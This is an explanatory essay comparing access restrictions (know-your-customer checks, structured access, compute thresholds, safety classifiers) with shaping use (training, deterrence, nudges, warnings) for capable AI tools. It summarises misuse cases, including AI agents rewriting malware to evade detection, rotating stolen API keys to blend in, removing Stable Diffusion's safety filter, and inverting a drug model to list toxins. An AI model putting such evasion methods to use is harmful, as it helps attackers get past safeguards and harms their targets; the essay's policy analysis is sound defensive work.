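# Restricting access to capable AI tools versus shaping how people use them

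## Who causes harm with an AI tool, and where it can be stopped

Harm from a capable AI tool can come from someone who intends it, someone who makes a mistake, or someone who has gained access to another person's account. Companies, employers and governments can reduce that harm in two broad ways. They can restrict access by deciding in advance who may use the tool or its strongest functions. Or they can leave the tool widely available and shape how people use it through training, rules, warnings, default settings and norms. Many arrangements combine the two.

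Software security shows why it is hard to choose between restricting access to AI tools and shaping how people use them. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. One, a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was on a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. Both now have fixes, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A model like this does the same work to find a flaw whether the user is an engineer who wants to repair it or an intruder who wants to exploit it.

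In May 2026 Google disclosed that a criminal group had an exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's makers (a "zero-day"), and said it believed the group had developed the exploit with AI. The exploit bypassed the second step of the login for a popular tool for administering computer systems, and the group planned to use it widely. Google's discovery of the plan may have prevented that, according to its *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the group's mistakes in using the exploit probably helped too.

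Finding serious flaws doesn't require an unreleased model either. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, urgently fixed two flaws that let a stranger run code on almost any server using it. The security firm Calif had found the first with help from an OpenAI model. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif said it used only generally available models, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model did. So other customers could have run the same search, though few of them know PHP that well.

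A technology that can serve protective or scientific work, and can also serve attack, is usually called *dual use*. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that AI is dual use on two levels. People can use the same system as it stands for good or bad purposes, and they can also modify a system that its makers built only for good ones. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, recount a case of the second kind, in which two researchers had a program that proposed new drug molecules and penalized toxic ones. They reversed that preference by swapping a 1 and a 0, then ran the program for a few hours on a 2015 laptop. It listed more than 40,000 toxins, some of which it predicted would be deadlier than known chemical weapons.

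### How people reach a model

What a company can do about misuse depends heavily on where the model runs. Many companies keep the model on their own servers and let customers reach it through a web page or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Each customer has an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. With this setup, the company can require a login, monitor requests, close an account, or withdraw a function that turns out to be dangerous.

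The maker of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the "weights"), and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without permission. Shevlane argues against relying on this route because the maker can't take back information once it is released, and people who receive it can pass it on. They can also remove any protections that came with it. Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

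### Three sources of harm

A **malicious user** means to do harm with the tool. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage operation that used the company's Claude models for much of its routine work, such as choosing targets, sending fraudulent emails and sorting stolen data. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it evaded detection. The operation, which Anthropic links to Russia, targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic published its most notable cases and says they aren't typical, so they are poor evidence of how common malicious users are.

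A **careless user** causes harm unintentionally, through haste, error or ignorance of the rules. In March 2025 a temporary employee of the New South Wales (NSW) Reconstruction Authority, an Australian state agency running a housing programme for a flood-prone region, uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT. It held personal information on 2,031 people, including names, addresses, dates of birth and some health details. The agency had not authorised the tool, so this was a case of *shadow AI*, employees' use of AI tools that their employer has not approved. Investigators found no sign that anyone outside the agency had accessed the data, according to its *Resilient Homes Program data breach*. The harm so far consists of exposure, worry and the cost of cleaning up, which is much less serious than espionage. But it took no skill or bad intent, and a great many office workers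 could do the same.

**Account misuse by outsiders** occurs when someone whom nobody approved uses a legitimate customer's access. Anthropic's report describes a case from the spring of 2026, in which a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist wrote a program that searched publicly posted software for API keys left there by accident, checked which keys worked, and rotated among them so that the requests blended in with the owners' own traffic. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, so its usage was recorded under the owners' accounts and names.

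The activist meant harm, so this case overlaps with the first. It needs a separate category because a check on the customer examines the wrong person. The customer was who they claimed to be, and their only fault was leaving a key exposed. According to Anthropic, stolen access most often comes from customers who expose their keys by mistake in public code, apps and websites. Some outsiders mean no harm. A colleague who borrows a login to finish work on time, for example, is also someone nobody approved.

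### From getting the tool to answering the harm

Anderljung and Hazell, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe the path to harm as a sequence they call the Misuse Chain. Someone acquires the capabilities needed for the misuse and carries it out, the misuse causes harm, and other people respond. A measure can change who has which capabilities, reduce the harm once the misuse has happened, or be part of the response afterwards.

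The criminals in Google's case needed an AI model, the skill to direct it, and some means of launching attacks at scale. The non-AI requirements also belong to the first step, and they are sometimes the better place to intervene. For example, a list of toxins is much less dangerous if no laboratory will make them. Google told the software's vendor about the flaw and the vendor issued a patch, which works at the harm stage because an exploit does little against a repaired system. Arresting the criminals or closing their accounts would be a response.

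Responses also affect the start of the chain. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation in Idaho, and officials took them seriously until the student confessed. Partly as a result, the US government's portal for comments on federal rules added tests meant to block automated submissions.

Restricting access applies at the first step, when someone is trying to get the tool, and shaping use applies at the second, when they already have it and are deciding what to do with it. Anderljung and Hazell give hardly any measures specific to the second step because they count only intentional harm as misuse and expressly exclude accidents and incompetence. Training is unlikely to change the mind of a malicious user, such as a spy, but the prospect of punishment might. Although punishment comes last in the chain, the threat of it can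 influence a decision made much earlier.

Shevlane's framework also covers unintended harm, which fits the chain fairly easily. The temporary employee in New South Wales got access to a tool, entered information that should not have gone into it and exposed people's data, and the agency then had to respond. It used both kinds of measures. It expanded staff training and issued guidance on AI (shaping use), and it tightened permissions on its own systems and limited manual downloads of data. It also added controls that block uploads of personal information to AI tools.

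Permission to use a tool doesn't ensure that a person uses it carefully. Grassley (2026), writing as chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, cited a Politico report that the acting head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. CISA said the director had permission for short-term and limited use. Grassley asked whether the allegations were accurate. If they were, the agency had approved a user who was careless.

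### Checks on people and checks on requests

The standard way to restrict access is a *know-your-customer check*, or KYC, which comes from banking. The company verifies who a customer is, and sometimes what they intend, before serving them. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that an AI company could check its customers against lists of known scammers, potential terrorists, or parties under US export restrictions. They call this a user restriction, and contrast it with a usage restriction, which makes some uses difficult or impossible for everyone.

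A *safety classifier* is a usage restriction. It is a smaller AI system that scans requests and answers and blocks the ones it rates as dangerous. It doesn't fit completely into either family, because it acts on the request without deciding who may have the tool or teaching or persuading anyone to behave differently. This helps against stolen keys, since a dangerous request looks the same whoever's key comes with it. But it also means that the engineer and the intruder get the same answer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The wording doesn't reveal whether the user is about to patch the code or break in.

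Companies can combine checks on users with checks on requests. Under its trusted-access programme, OpenAI's classifiers block fewer requests from security workers the company has vetted. Anderljung and Hazell propose that a company could track each user's requests over time, and investigate or limit users whose requests keep looking suspicious. Repeated suspicious requests are better evidence about a user than a single odd question.

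### The trade-off between misuse and use

Almost any measure that hinders bad uses also hinders good ones. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and they think it tends to be worst for measures early in the chain of events leading to harm, because the people applying them know so little. When someone asks for an account, nothing has happened yet, whereas after a break-in investigators can look at what the person did and to whom. This is why societies mostly deal with crime by catching offenders and seldom by restricting access to the means of committing it.

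They express the trade-off as two ratios multiplied together:

Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of good uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a good use)

Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of good uses caught) × (average effect on a misuse caught ÷ average effect on a good use caught)

The value ratio describes the tool before any measure is applied, and the targetedness ratio describes the measure itself. The paper's prose definition of targetedness has the fraction upside down, but its equation fits the argument. Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm a measure prevents divided by the good it destroys, so anything above 1 is a net gain, before counting the cost of running the measure.

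For illustration, suppose 10,000 people use a flaw-finding tool, 10 of them are malicious, and each malicious user does 500 times as much harm as a lawful user does good. The tool then does about twice as much good as harm, so the value ratio is about 0.5. Withdrawing it from everyone stops all the misuse and all the lawful use. Targetedness is therefore 1, its product with the value ratio is 0.5, and the good lost is about twice the harm prevented. Now suppose a check keeps out 8 of the 10 malicious users and wrongly turns away 4% of the lawful ones. Targetedness is 20 and the product is about 10, so the check prevents about ten times as much harm as the good it blocks. But if malicious users can lie their way past the check, so that it stops only 1 of the 10, and the paperwork drives off 30% of the lawful users, the product drops to about 0.17. The check then prevents less harm per unit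 of good lost than withdrawing the tool altogether.

Much therefore depends on error rates and on how bad the worst misuse could be. Anderljung and Hazell consider restrictions on capabilities most defensible where later measures are not enough, the potential harm is very large, and the restrictions can be targeted. Their example of the first condition is nuclear weapons, which are so difficult to defend against that states try to stop others from getting them at all.

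The formula leaves out the resources needed to run a measure. These are the main drawback of staff training, since a course takes up working hours but refuses nobody's request. The formula also leaves out careless users, although harmful mistakes could be counted in the same way as misuses, and it ignores how a measure's effect changes over time. A check on an API may work well until another developer publishes an open-weight model that is about as capable, and people may forget a lesson within months. Choosing between restricting access and shaping use therefore requires asking which source of harm each measure addresses, what its drawbacks are, and how long it will work.

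## The case for restricting who gets access

People who favour restricting access to a capable AI tool base their case on the harm its worst users could do. If one customer in a million could use the tool to start an epidemic, the good that everyone else does with it might not make up for the damage. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) makes this case for AI tools that design proteins and genomes, because of fears that someone will use them to design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) warns that future general-purpose models could let non-experts design biological weapons, or could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks automatically.

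User training is unlikely to stop someone building a weapon, since they already know it is against the rules. Feldman and colleagues write that for biosecurity, "it is impossible to deter misuse without restrictions". Punishment after an epidemic would come too late for the victims.

Nobody can recall a published model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, states that "once released, they cannot be contained". Shevlane adds that developers find it hard to forecast what a technology will do, partly because its effects depend on later changes, such as which other technologies people can combine it with. Developers who may be wrong about those effects have good reason to keep the ability to change course.

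A company that hosts its own model can withdraw access after release. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its Mythos and Fable models for every user after the US government put them under export controls, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The maker of an open-weight model could not have done this. Similarly, Egan and Heim argue that a company that rents out remote access to its chips can cut a customer off at any time, while a seller can't take back a chip that has gone abroad.

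The points above support some kind of restriction. Feldman and colleagues argue for basing it on the person rather than the request, because biological screening has a weakness. Software that compares a new genetic sequence with those of known pathogens will miss a design that resembles none of them, and no current method reliably predicts whether a new design will be toxic or cause disease. Even when a provider can't tell whether an output is dangerous, it can still judge whether to trust the person receiving it.

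They also think restricting access would place little burden on lawful users. A designed protein has little practical use until someone tests it in a laboratory, so most people with a serious use for these tools already belong to an institution or work with one. "Access to these tools is a privilege, not a right," they write. They don't say this of chatbots, which a large part of the population uses for legitimate purposes. The argument therefore works best for specialised biological tools. Applying it to a general-purpose model requires a way to withhold the dangerous functions and leave the rest available.

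### Structured access

In 2022, Shevlane proposed *structured access*, in which a developer uses technical and sometimes bureaucratic means to control how people interact with a model. The controls are meant to stop users from causing harm with the model, deliberately or accidentally, and from altering or copying it to get around the limits.

Restricting access relies on a model being both a file that people can inspect and copy and a tool that does useful work on a suitable computer. A developer can let chosen people use the tool in certain ways without giving them the file. Publishing only part of the information works badly by comparison. Researchers at Microsoft, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT often gave offensive answers, published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Some people couldn't use it, while others found substitute code online and had the complete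 model.

Shevlane distinguishes controls built into the AI system (*software-level*) from controls built into the procedure for accessing it (*procedural*). Suppose a developer doesn't want its language model used to diagnose illnesses. It could remove medical text from the training data, a software-level control, or vet its customers and turn away anyone who wants the model for diagnosis, a procedural control. Vetting leaves the medical text in the training data, so a student can still use the model to revise for an exam.

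When OpenAI first offered GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, it relied heavily on procedures for deciding which uses to permit. It generally allowed uses such as extracting keywords, banned spam, and judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. It also preferred outside developers to build narrow products. A chatbot that answers only mathematics questions gives its users few opportunities to cause harm, so structured access can reduce harm from careless users as well as malicious ones.

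These controls stop working if users can alter the model or make their own version. Hosting the model prevents direct tampering, but a user can still train a new model on its answers, so Shevlane suggests capping the number of queries. For models that run on the customer's hardware, researchers have tried methods such as encrypting the parameters so that the model works well only with a secret key. Shevlane considers this kind of protection hard to achieve.

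One objection to structured access is that it gives AI companies a great deal of power. Shevlane answers that governments could regulate who gets access, as they do when they ban shops from selling alcohol to children. He also argues that publishing a model lets people use it freely but gives them no say over how others use it. That is a fair reply to the claim that open release is democratic, but it doesn't make governments any more likely to regulate access.

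### How a know-your-customer check works

To vet customers, a provider needs a procedure, and most proposals borrow one from banking. Imagine that a small company asks an AI provider for access to a model's strongest biological functions. A full check, assembled from bank rules and the proposals based on them, would go roughly like this:

1. The provider establishes who the customer is. Egan and Heim's list includes the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number, which the provider checks against government registries.
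2. It finds the *beneficial owners*, the people behind the company. Under the US Treasury definition that Egan and Heim use, these are individuals who exercise substantial control over it or hold at least 25% of it. Five partners with 20% each would all fall below the ownership line, so the provider would also have to ask who is in charge.
3. It asks what the tool is for. The company says it is developing an influenza vaccine.
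4. It rates the risk. Warning signs include a name on a US sanctions list, money from an unclear source and strong ties to a country of concern. A high-risk customer gets a closer look, which may include a search for news reports linking it to crime.
5. It monitors use. Sequences resembling influenza proteins fit a vaccine project. If a customer had claimed to be analysing mitochondrial genomes (the small separate set of DNA in a cell's energy-producing structures), Feldman and colleagues would want someone to review the mismatch.
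6. It reports suspicious customers. Banks report to the government, and Egan and Heim would have providers of computing power do the same.
7. It refuses service, or withdraws it. Feldman and colleagues want a person to review each case before any suspension, because the automatic warnings will often be wrong.

If an outsider steals the vaccine company's API key, only the monitoring has a chance of revealing it.

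### Egan and Heim: checking who rents computing power

Egan and Heim would apply these checks to companies that rent out "compute", the large numbers of specialised chips needed to train an advanced model. The checks are meant to catch people who might build a dangerous model, not people who misuse an existing one. The two problems are related because a group with enough rented chips can train its own model and ignore every restriction on other companies' models. When Egan and Heim wrote, US cloud providers were not required to verify who was renting advanced AI chips, and Chinese organisations that couldn't buy the best US chips could still use them through the cloud.

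Their scheme starts at a threshold, measured by the total number of calculations a customer's project uses. Providers already bill by the hour for each chip, so they can work out the total without looking at the customer's data:

Total operations = number of chips × seconds of use × operations per second per chip

For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second will perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Egan and Heim suggested setting the threshold at the amount of computation used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, which they estimated cost about $50 million to train. Only a handful of projects would have reached that threshold at the time. The provider would get a warning when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off any customer who reached it without having passed the check.

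Above the threshold, the provider would identify the customer and its owners, ask what the compute is for, keep records, and report customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government. The government could also require providers to get a licence before supplying this much compute to organisations on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of organisations under export restrictions.

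Egan and Heim acknowledge gaps in the scheme. It would miss some less advanced models that raise concerns about biochemical weapons but don't need huge amounts of compute. It also leaves open what to do about people who rent chips to run a finished model instead of training one. It wouldn't cover companies that use their own data centres, though Egan and Heim would consider extending it to them. And as training methods improve, developers can get the same capability from fewer calculations, so the government would have to keep revising the threshold.

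Customers might also split a project among several providers or hide behind shell companies. Bank customers similarly broke up large transactions to stay under a $10,000 reporting limit. Egan and Heim expect splitting to be harder with AI, because training works best on one large cluster of closely connected chips. An order worth tens of millions of dollars also usually involves negotiating with a sales team, who will want to know who is paying.

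### The US rule on cloud customers

The US government had already started work on a lighter check covering many more customers. Hackers abroad were renting American servers, using them for an attack and moving on before investigators could identify them. In January 2021, Executive Order 13984 directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify their foreign customers. That September, the department asked the public how to design the rules in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), and received 21 comments.

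In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 called for cloud providers also to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and to make sure that foreign resellers of their services verified customers too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024) put all of this into a draft rule. The draft would also let the Commerce Secretary restrict accounts for particular foreigners, or for customers from countries where many people use US cloud services for attacks. Providers with a good programme for preventing abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

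This would have been a large change, since providers normally asked for little more than an email address and a payment method. The duty covered only foreign customers, but a provider would have had to learn something about all its customers to know which ones were foreign.

The draft drew 522 comments, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. In the earlier round, some commenters had said attackers were savvy enough to avoid identity checks. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) likewise called the plan ineffective, and warned that it would create privacy risks and make US cloud companies less competitive. Feldgoise and Dohmen's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* supported the identity checks but wanted the government to delay the AI reports until allies agreed to matching rules.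 The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* noted downsides of identity checks and favoured work on the programmes that would exempt providers from them.

Nearly six years after Order 13984, Commerce doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, listed the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy of the text from March 2025. A new executive order had revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. A presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026), dated 24 March 2026, records that revocation and still lists Order 13984 among the measures against foreign cyberattacks. The revocation removed the order that called for the reports on AI training and the duties for resellers, but the order behind the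 identity checks remains.

### Checking who uses a model's strongest functions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an access review for people who want to use a model's dual-use capabilities. The company would first decide which uses justify access, then ask each applicant to state their intended use. It could check government identification, lists of known terrorists, news coverage and the applicant's past requests to the model. After approving an applicant, it would watch for connections from sanctioned countries, sudden jumps in usage and changes in account ownership. It could also penalise users who let unapproved people into their accounts, to encourage them to protect their passwords and keys.

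The company then has to separate the dangerous capability from everything else. It could give the public a model without the capability, and give approved users the complete model through a separate, secured connection. This requires removing the capability, and Google DeepMind notes that researchers dispute whether current methods really do that. Alternatively, the company could give everyone the complete model and check a user's permission only when a request involves the dangerous capability. Most people would then avoid an identity check, but any request the company failed to recognise as dangerous would get through.

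Feldman and colleagues would have research institutions do much of the vetting. A scientist would apply through a university, hospital or company, which would confirm their identity and vouch for the project. The tool's host would decide which institutions to trust, and would set stricter standards for a model that can design whole genomes than for a small protein model. Independent researchers could ask an institution to sponsor them. If an institution kept vouching for people who caused trouble, all its staff could lose access. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) also ties access to the risk of the tool, and points out that an API with proper oversight can make a tool available to more people.

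AI companies' existing measures are more modest. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four vendors and finds that all of them offer some way to identify API customers and trace their requests, which it distinguishes from full know-your-customer (KYC) checks. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and some customers can arrange for it to keep no data. Google keeps its logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain powerful models. An investigation that starts six months after an attack may therefore have few records to examine. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise of KYC screening "for users with high output needs", but finds little evidence that the company's containment measures, including access controls, would be sufficient.

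### Proposals for frontier APIs

The most detailed recent proposals for restricting API access to leading models respond to *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation is often legitimate, but US companies accuse Chinese rivals of doing it on a huge scale without permission. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and that one network ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

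AI companies were already screening customers at sign-up. CNAS says their defences as a whole have detected major campaigns but are insufficient, because intermediaries resell access under other people's credentials. One such business lists "ban cost" among its operating expenses. It treats losing an account as a business expense, so teaching it about acceptable use would be pointless.

CNAS therefore wants controls on intermediaries as well as accounts. It recommends that a US government centre for AI standards publish guidance on verifying business customers, and that the Commerce Department put foreign intermediaries on the Entity List if they lack adequate know-your-customer checks and have been used for distillation. But listing them may not stop US companies from answering their requests, so CNAS also asks Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department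 explicit authority over remote access to controlled technology.

A second bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April 2026. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would create a public list of offenders, authorise sanctions against them, and set up a voluntary channel for AI companies to share information with the government. It also takes seriously the cloud industry's worry about the compliance burden. These measures target companies copying models, not individuals planning attacks, but a copy may lack the original's safeguards, and its owner is free to share it.

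### What the proposals assume

Each proposal needs some visible sign that separates dangerous users from the rest. Egan and Heim look for very large compute orders and who is behind them, which works only if dangerous projects are big. The US draft rule uses nationality, so it wouldn't catch an American attacker. Google DeepMind looks at a user's stated purpose and record, but someone planning a first offence may have a clean record. Feldman and colleagues rely on institutions knowing their own staff. That should keep out most strangers, but a trusted scientist who turned malicious would have the right credentials. CNAS would judge intermediaries by their past conduct, but an intermediary can close and reopen under a new name.

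A refusal also achieves little if the customer can go elsewhere. Feldman and colleagues suggest that providers share lists of the people and institutions they have excluded, but Just Security reports that uncertainty about competition law has limited how much AI companies tell one another about distillation. Egan and Heim expect that strict rules in the US alone would eventually push some customers abroad, so they want allies to adopt the same scheme and would threaten to withhold US chips as a last resort. Neither shared lists nor allied rules would help if customers could use a good enough open-weight model instead, and *Beyond the Binary* describes open-weight models as rapidly catching up with closed ones.

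The cost of checking users depends mostly on how many must be checked. If a check costs $100, vetting 50 very large customers costs $5,000, and vetting 50 million ordinary ones costs $5 billion. Egan and Heim, who cite estimates that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022, keep the number down with a high threshold. Feldman and colleagues limit checks to users of specialised tools, and expect a one-time application to add little to the approvals scientists already need. A company that checked every user of a popular chatbot would have far more people to vet, and its checks would need to prevent far more harm to justify the expense.

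## The case for shaping how people use the tools

An identity check would not have stopped the data breach in New South Wales, because the temporary employee who caused it would have passed. People who favour shaping use begin their argument with users like this employee, because nearly everyone who opens a general-purpose chatbot wants help with something ordinary, such as an email or code.

Small error rates add up across many users. If one well-meaning user in a thousand makes one serious slip a year, a million such users make 1,000 slips, and vetting them all would have prevented hardly any. It is harder to show that carelessness causes most everyday harmful incidents, because many are never counted. An employee who pastes a client's file into a chatbot, for example, may never find out that anything went wrong. The claim rests mainly on how many well-meaning users there are, and it is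 about the number of incidents, not their total harm.

Restricting access also works one tool at a time. An employer who blocks a chatbot on office computers hasn't blocked it on anyone's phone. People keep their habits when they switch devices or tools. Someone who has learned not to give customers' health records to an outside service can apply that lesson to a product released after their training.

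Better habits can even reduce account misuse by outsiders. The activist who attacked European parties and media used API keys stolen from careless developers. More careful developers would have left fewer keys to find.

### Four ways to change behaviour

The simplest explanation for misuse is that people don't know the risks or the rules. If so, telling them should help, especially newcomers. It should do nothing for an employee who knows a client's file is confidential and pastes it into an AI tool anyway to meet a deadline. Knowledge also goes out of date as the tools change, so one course is unlikely to be enough.

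Deterrence works on people who know the rules. They compare what they gain with the chance and consequences of getting caught. Suppose pasting a confidential file saves an employee an hour worth £30, and discovery would cost them £20,000 in lost earnings. They paste the file if they put the chance of discovery at one in a thousand, because the expected cost is £20, but not if they put it at one in a hundred, which raises the expected cost to £200.

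Deterrence depends on how likely people think they are to be caught, so visible enforcement should work better than a severe penalty that nobody expects to face. The UK's National Crime Agency has applied this to *denial-of-service attacks*, which flood a website or an internet connection with traffic until it stops working. It ran websites that pretended to sell such attacks, then announced this but wouldn't reveal how many there were. Buyers now "can't be sure who is actually behind" such sites. Deterrence should therefore be weak wherever people feel anonymous.

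People also copy the people around them. If social norms drive behaviour, a written rule will fail in an office where managers openly ignore it, and a newcomer will learn good practice from careful colleagues without taking a course. Scientists' codes of conduct rely partly on this pressure. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, describe Dutch police adverts that asked gamers whether they wanted to stop their friends from playing for the sake of a prank. Social messages like this drew the most clicks in a 14-week test of different adverts. Google displayed the adverts 71,475 times, and people clicked on them 4,457 times (about 6%). But Moneva and Leukfeldt point out that the adverts that attract the most attention don't necessarily change behaviour the most.

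Defaults and prompts change the situation without trying to change what people believe. A chatbot could ask "Does this contain personal information?" when someone uploads a spreadsheet, or a work account could keep no data unless the user chose to save it. Behavioural economists call such measures *nudges* because they steer a choice without removing any options. They should work even on people who have learned nothing about using the tools, and a prompt should work best just before someone acts.

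However, people who rely on a prompt in one product lose its protection when they use a tool without it. The claim that good practice carries over to the next tool therefore depends on knowledge and norms.

### Usage policies, workplace rules and Article 4

An AI company's usage policy typically lists forbidden uses and warns that the company may suspend accounts. Customers who read the policy learn which uses are forbidden and have a reason to avoid them. Someone using a stolen API key has little such reason, since the company would suspend the key owner's account.

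People are more likely to follow rules about AI use at work, because their employer can discipline them, colleagues can see what they do, and the IT department can make an approved tool the easiest one to open. Staff may still use unapproved tools (shadow AI).

The European Union has made part of this approach compulsory. Article 4 of its AI Act applies to companies that provide AI systems and to "deployers", the organisations that use them. From 2 February 2025, both had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others operating AI on their behalf, according to Interface's policy brief *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026). The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.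 The duty covers ordinary chatbots and organisations of every size, and it extends to contractors but not to people using a chatbot for their own purposes.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, kept this duty but loosened it. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to make it purely voluntary, while the European Parliament wanted more prescriptive wording. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the result as a binding "obligation of means", which requires effort rather than a particular outcome. Since 27 July 2026, organisations have had to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but under the new text they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

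The amended article also tells the European Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply. In the meantime, organisations have a lot of freedom. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *AI literacy* that they don't need a standard course, outside certification or an AI officer, and don't face regular advance checks. It suggests they work out who uses which systems and what the risks are, then design training to fit. It also recommends evaluating the training regularly and repeating it as the tools change.

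It also recommends recording what the training covered, how long it took and who attended, because regulators or courts might treat a lack of AI literacy as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. Attendance is the easiest of these to record, but it doesn't show whether anyone stopped pasting client files into chatbots. Article 4 relies almost entirely on knowledge, so if people mostly break rules they already understand, an employer could comply in full and see no change. Trials of phishing training help to test this possibility.

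### Warnings aimed at would-be offenders

Everything so far concerns people who mean well. Norms and warnings probably can't influence the bioweapon builder imagined by Feldman and colleagues, but many people who break the law online are young, curious or undecided. Police forces and websites have tried to reach them just as they look for something illegal.

Websites called "booters" sell denial-of-service attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, and many of the targets are people playing online games. From late December 2017 to June 2018, British police bought Google adverts that appeared when young people in the UK searched for booters. The adverts warned them that the attacks were illegal.

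Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, counted weekly attacks using decoy servers that attackers mistook for usable equipment. They compared the UK with the US, where the adverts didn't appear. Attacks grew in both countries during 2017, with a trend slope of 3.2 in the UK and 5.3 in the US. During the campaign, the US slope rose to 6.8, while the UK slope fell to −0.1, which is practically flat. UK attacks didn't start growing again until August, some weeks after the adverts stopped.

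Collier and colleagues think the campaign put off newcomers by informing them, rather than by making them fear punishment. Booter customers commonly believed that the attacks did little harm and were effectively legal, and the adverts contradicted both beliefs. The researchers add that messages are fairly cheap and keep young people out of the criminal justice system.

The police didn't randomise the adverts, though, and other events may also have affected the number of attacks. On 19 December 2017, just before the adverts began, a young man received a suspended sentence in the UK for offences connected with a large booter, although the dip in British attacks after that lasted only about three weeks. Police also shut down another big booter in April 2018. The researchers knew which country each victim was in but had to assume that many of the attackers lived there too.

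Later campaigns did worse. Moneva and Leukfeldt evaluated seven that police ran in six European countries in 2021 and 2022. They used the same kind of attack data, with six countries without adverts as a comparison. Five campaigns had no clear effect. Attacks fell by 36% during the Portuguese campaign and rose by 30% during one of the Dutch ones. With seven tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce at least one "significant" result about 30% of the time, so neither figure is strong evidence of an effect.

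Moneva and Leukfeldt point out that British police were also visiting potential offenders at home during the same period, which may explain why the British campaign looked so much better. A visit from a police officer is a much stronger message than a line of text above search results, and the combination may have achieved what the adverts couldn't alone. Adverts on their own look unreliable, although the later study could have missed a real effect because many attacks come from abroad, where nobody saw the adverts. In one booter's records, only 48% of the attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands.

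Randomised experiments provide firmer evidence about a single decision. Prichard, Scanlan and Krone (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, set up a decoy website and randomly divided the 528 people who tried to reach it into three groups. One group went straight to the landing page, and 60% of them tried to enter the site. A second group first saw a text warning that sharing sexual images of people who appear to be under 18 is illegal, and 43% tried to enter. The third group saw the same text with an animation, and 38% tried to enter.

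The warnings turned back roughly a quarter to two fifths of the people who would otherwise have entered the site. CrimeSolutions, a US government site that rates crime prevention programmes, classes such warnings as "Effective". The evidence it describes includes a second randomised trial, which for legal and ethical reasons used lawful pornography in place of illegal material. But these trials recorded only whether people tried to enter one unfamiliar website, so they can't show whether those who turned back looked elsewhere.

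Since 2013, Google has shown a message to people who appear to be searching for child sexual abuse material. The old message mostly explained how to report such material. In February 2025, Google introduced new wording in some countries that focused more on the consequences of looking for it and linked to confidential help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared about 697,000 search sessions in nine countries that got the new message with 372,000 in five that never had a message. The new wording cut the share of sessions with a repeat search by 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0).

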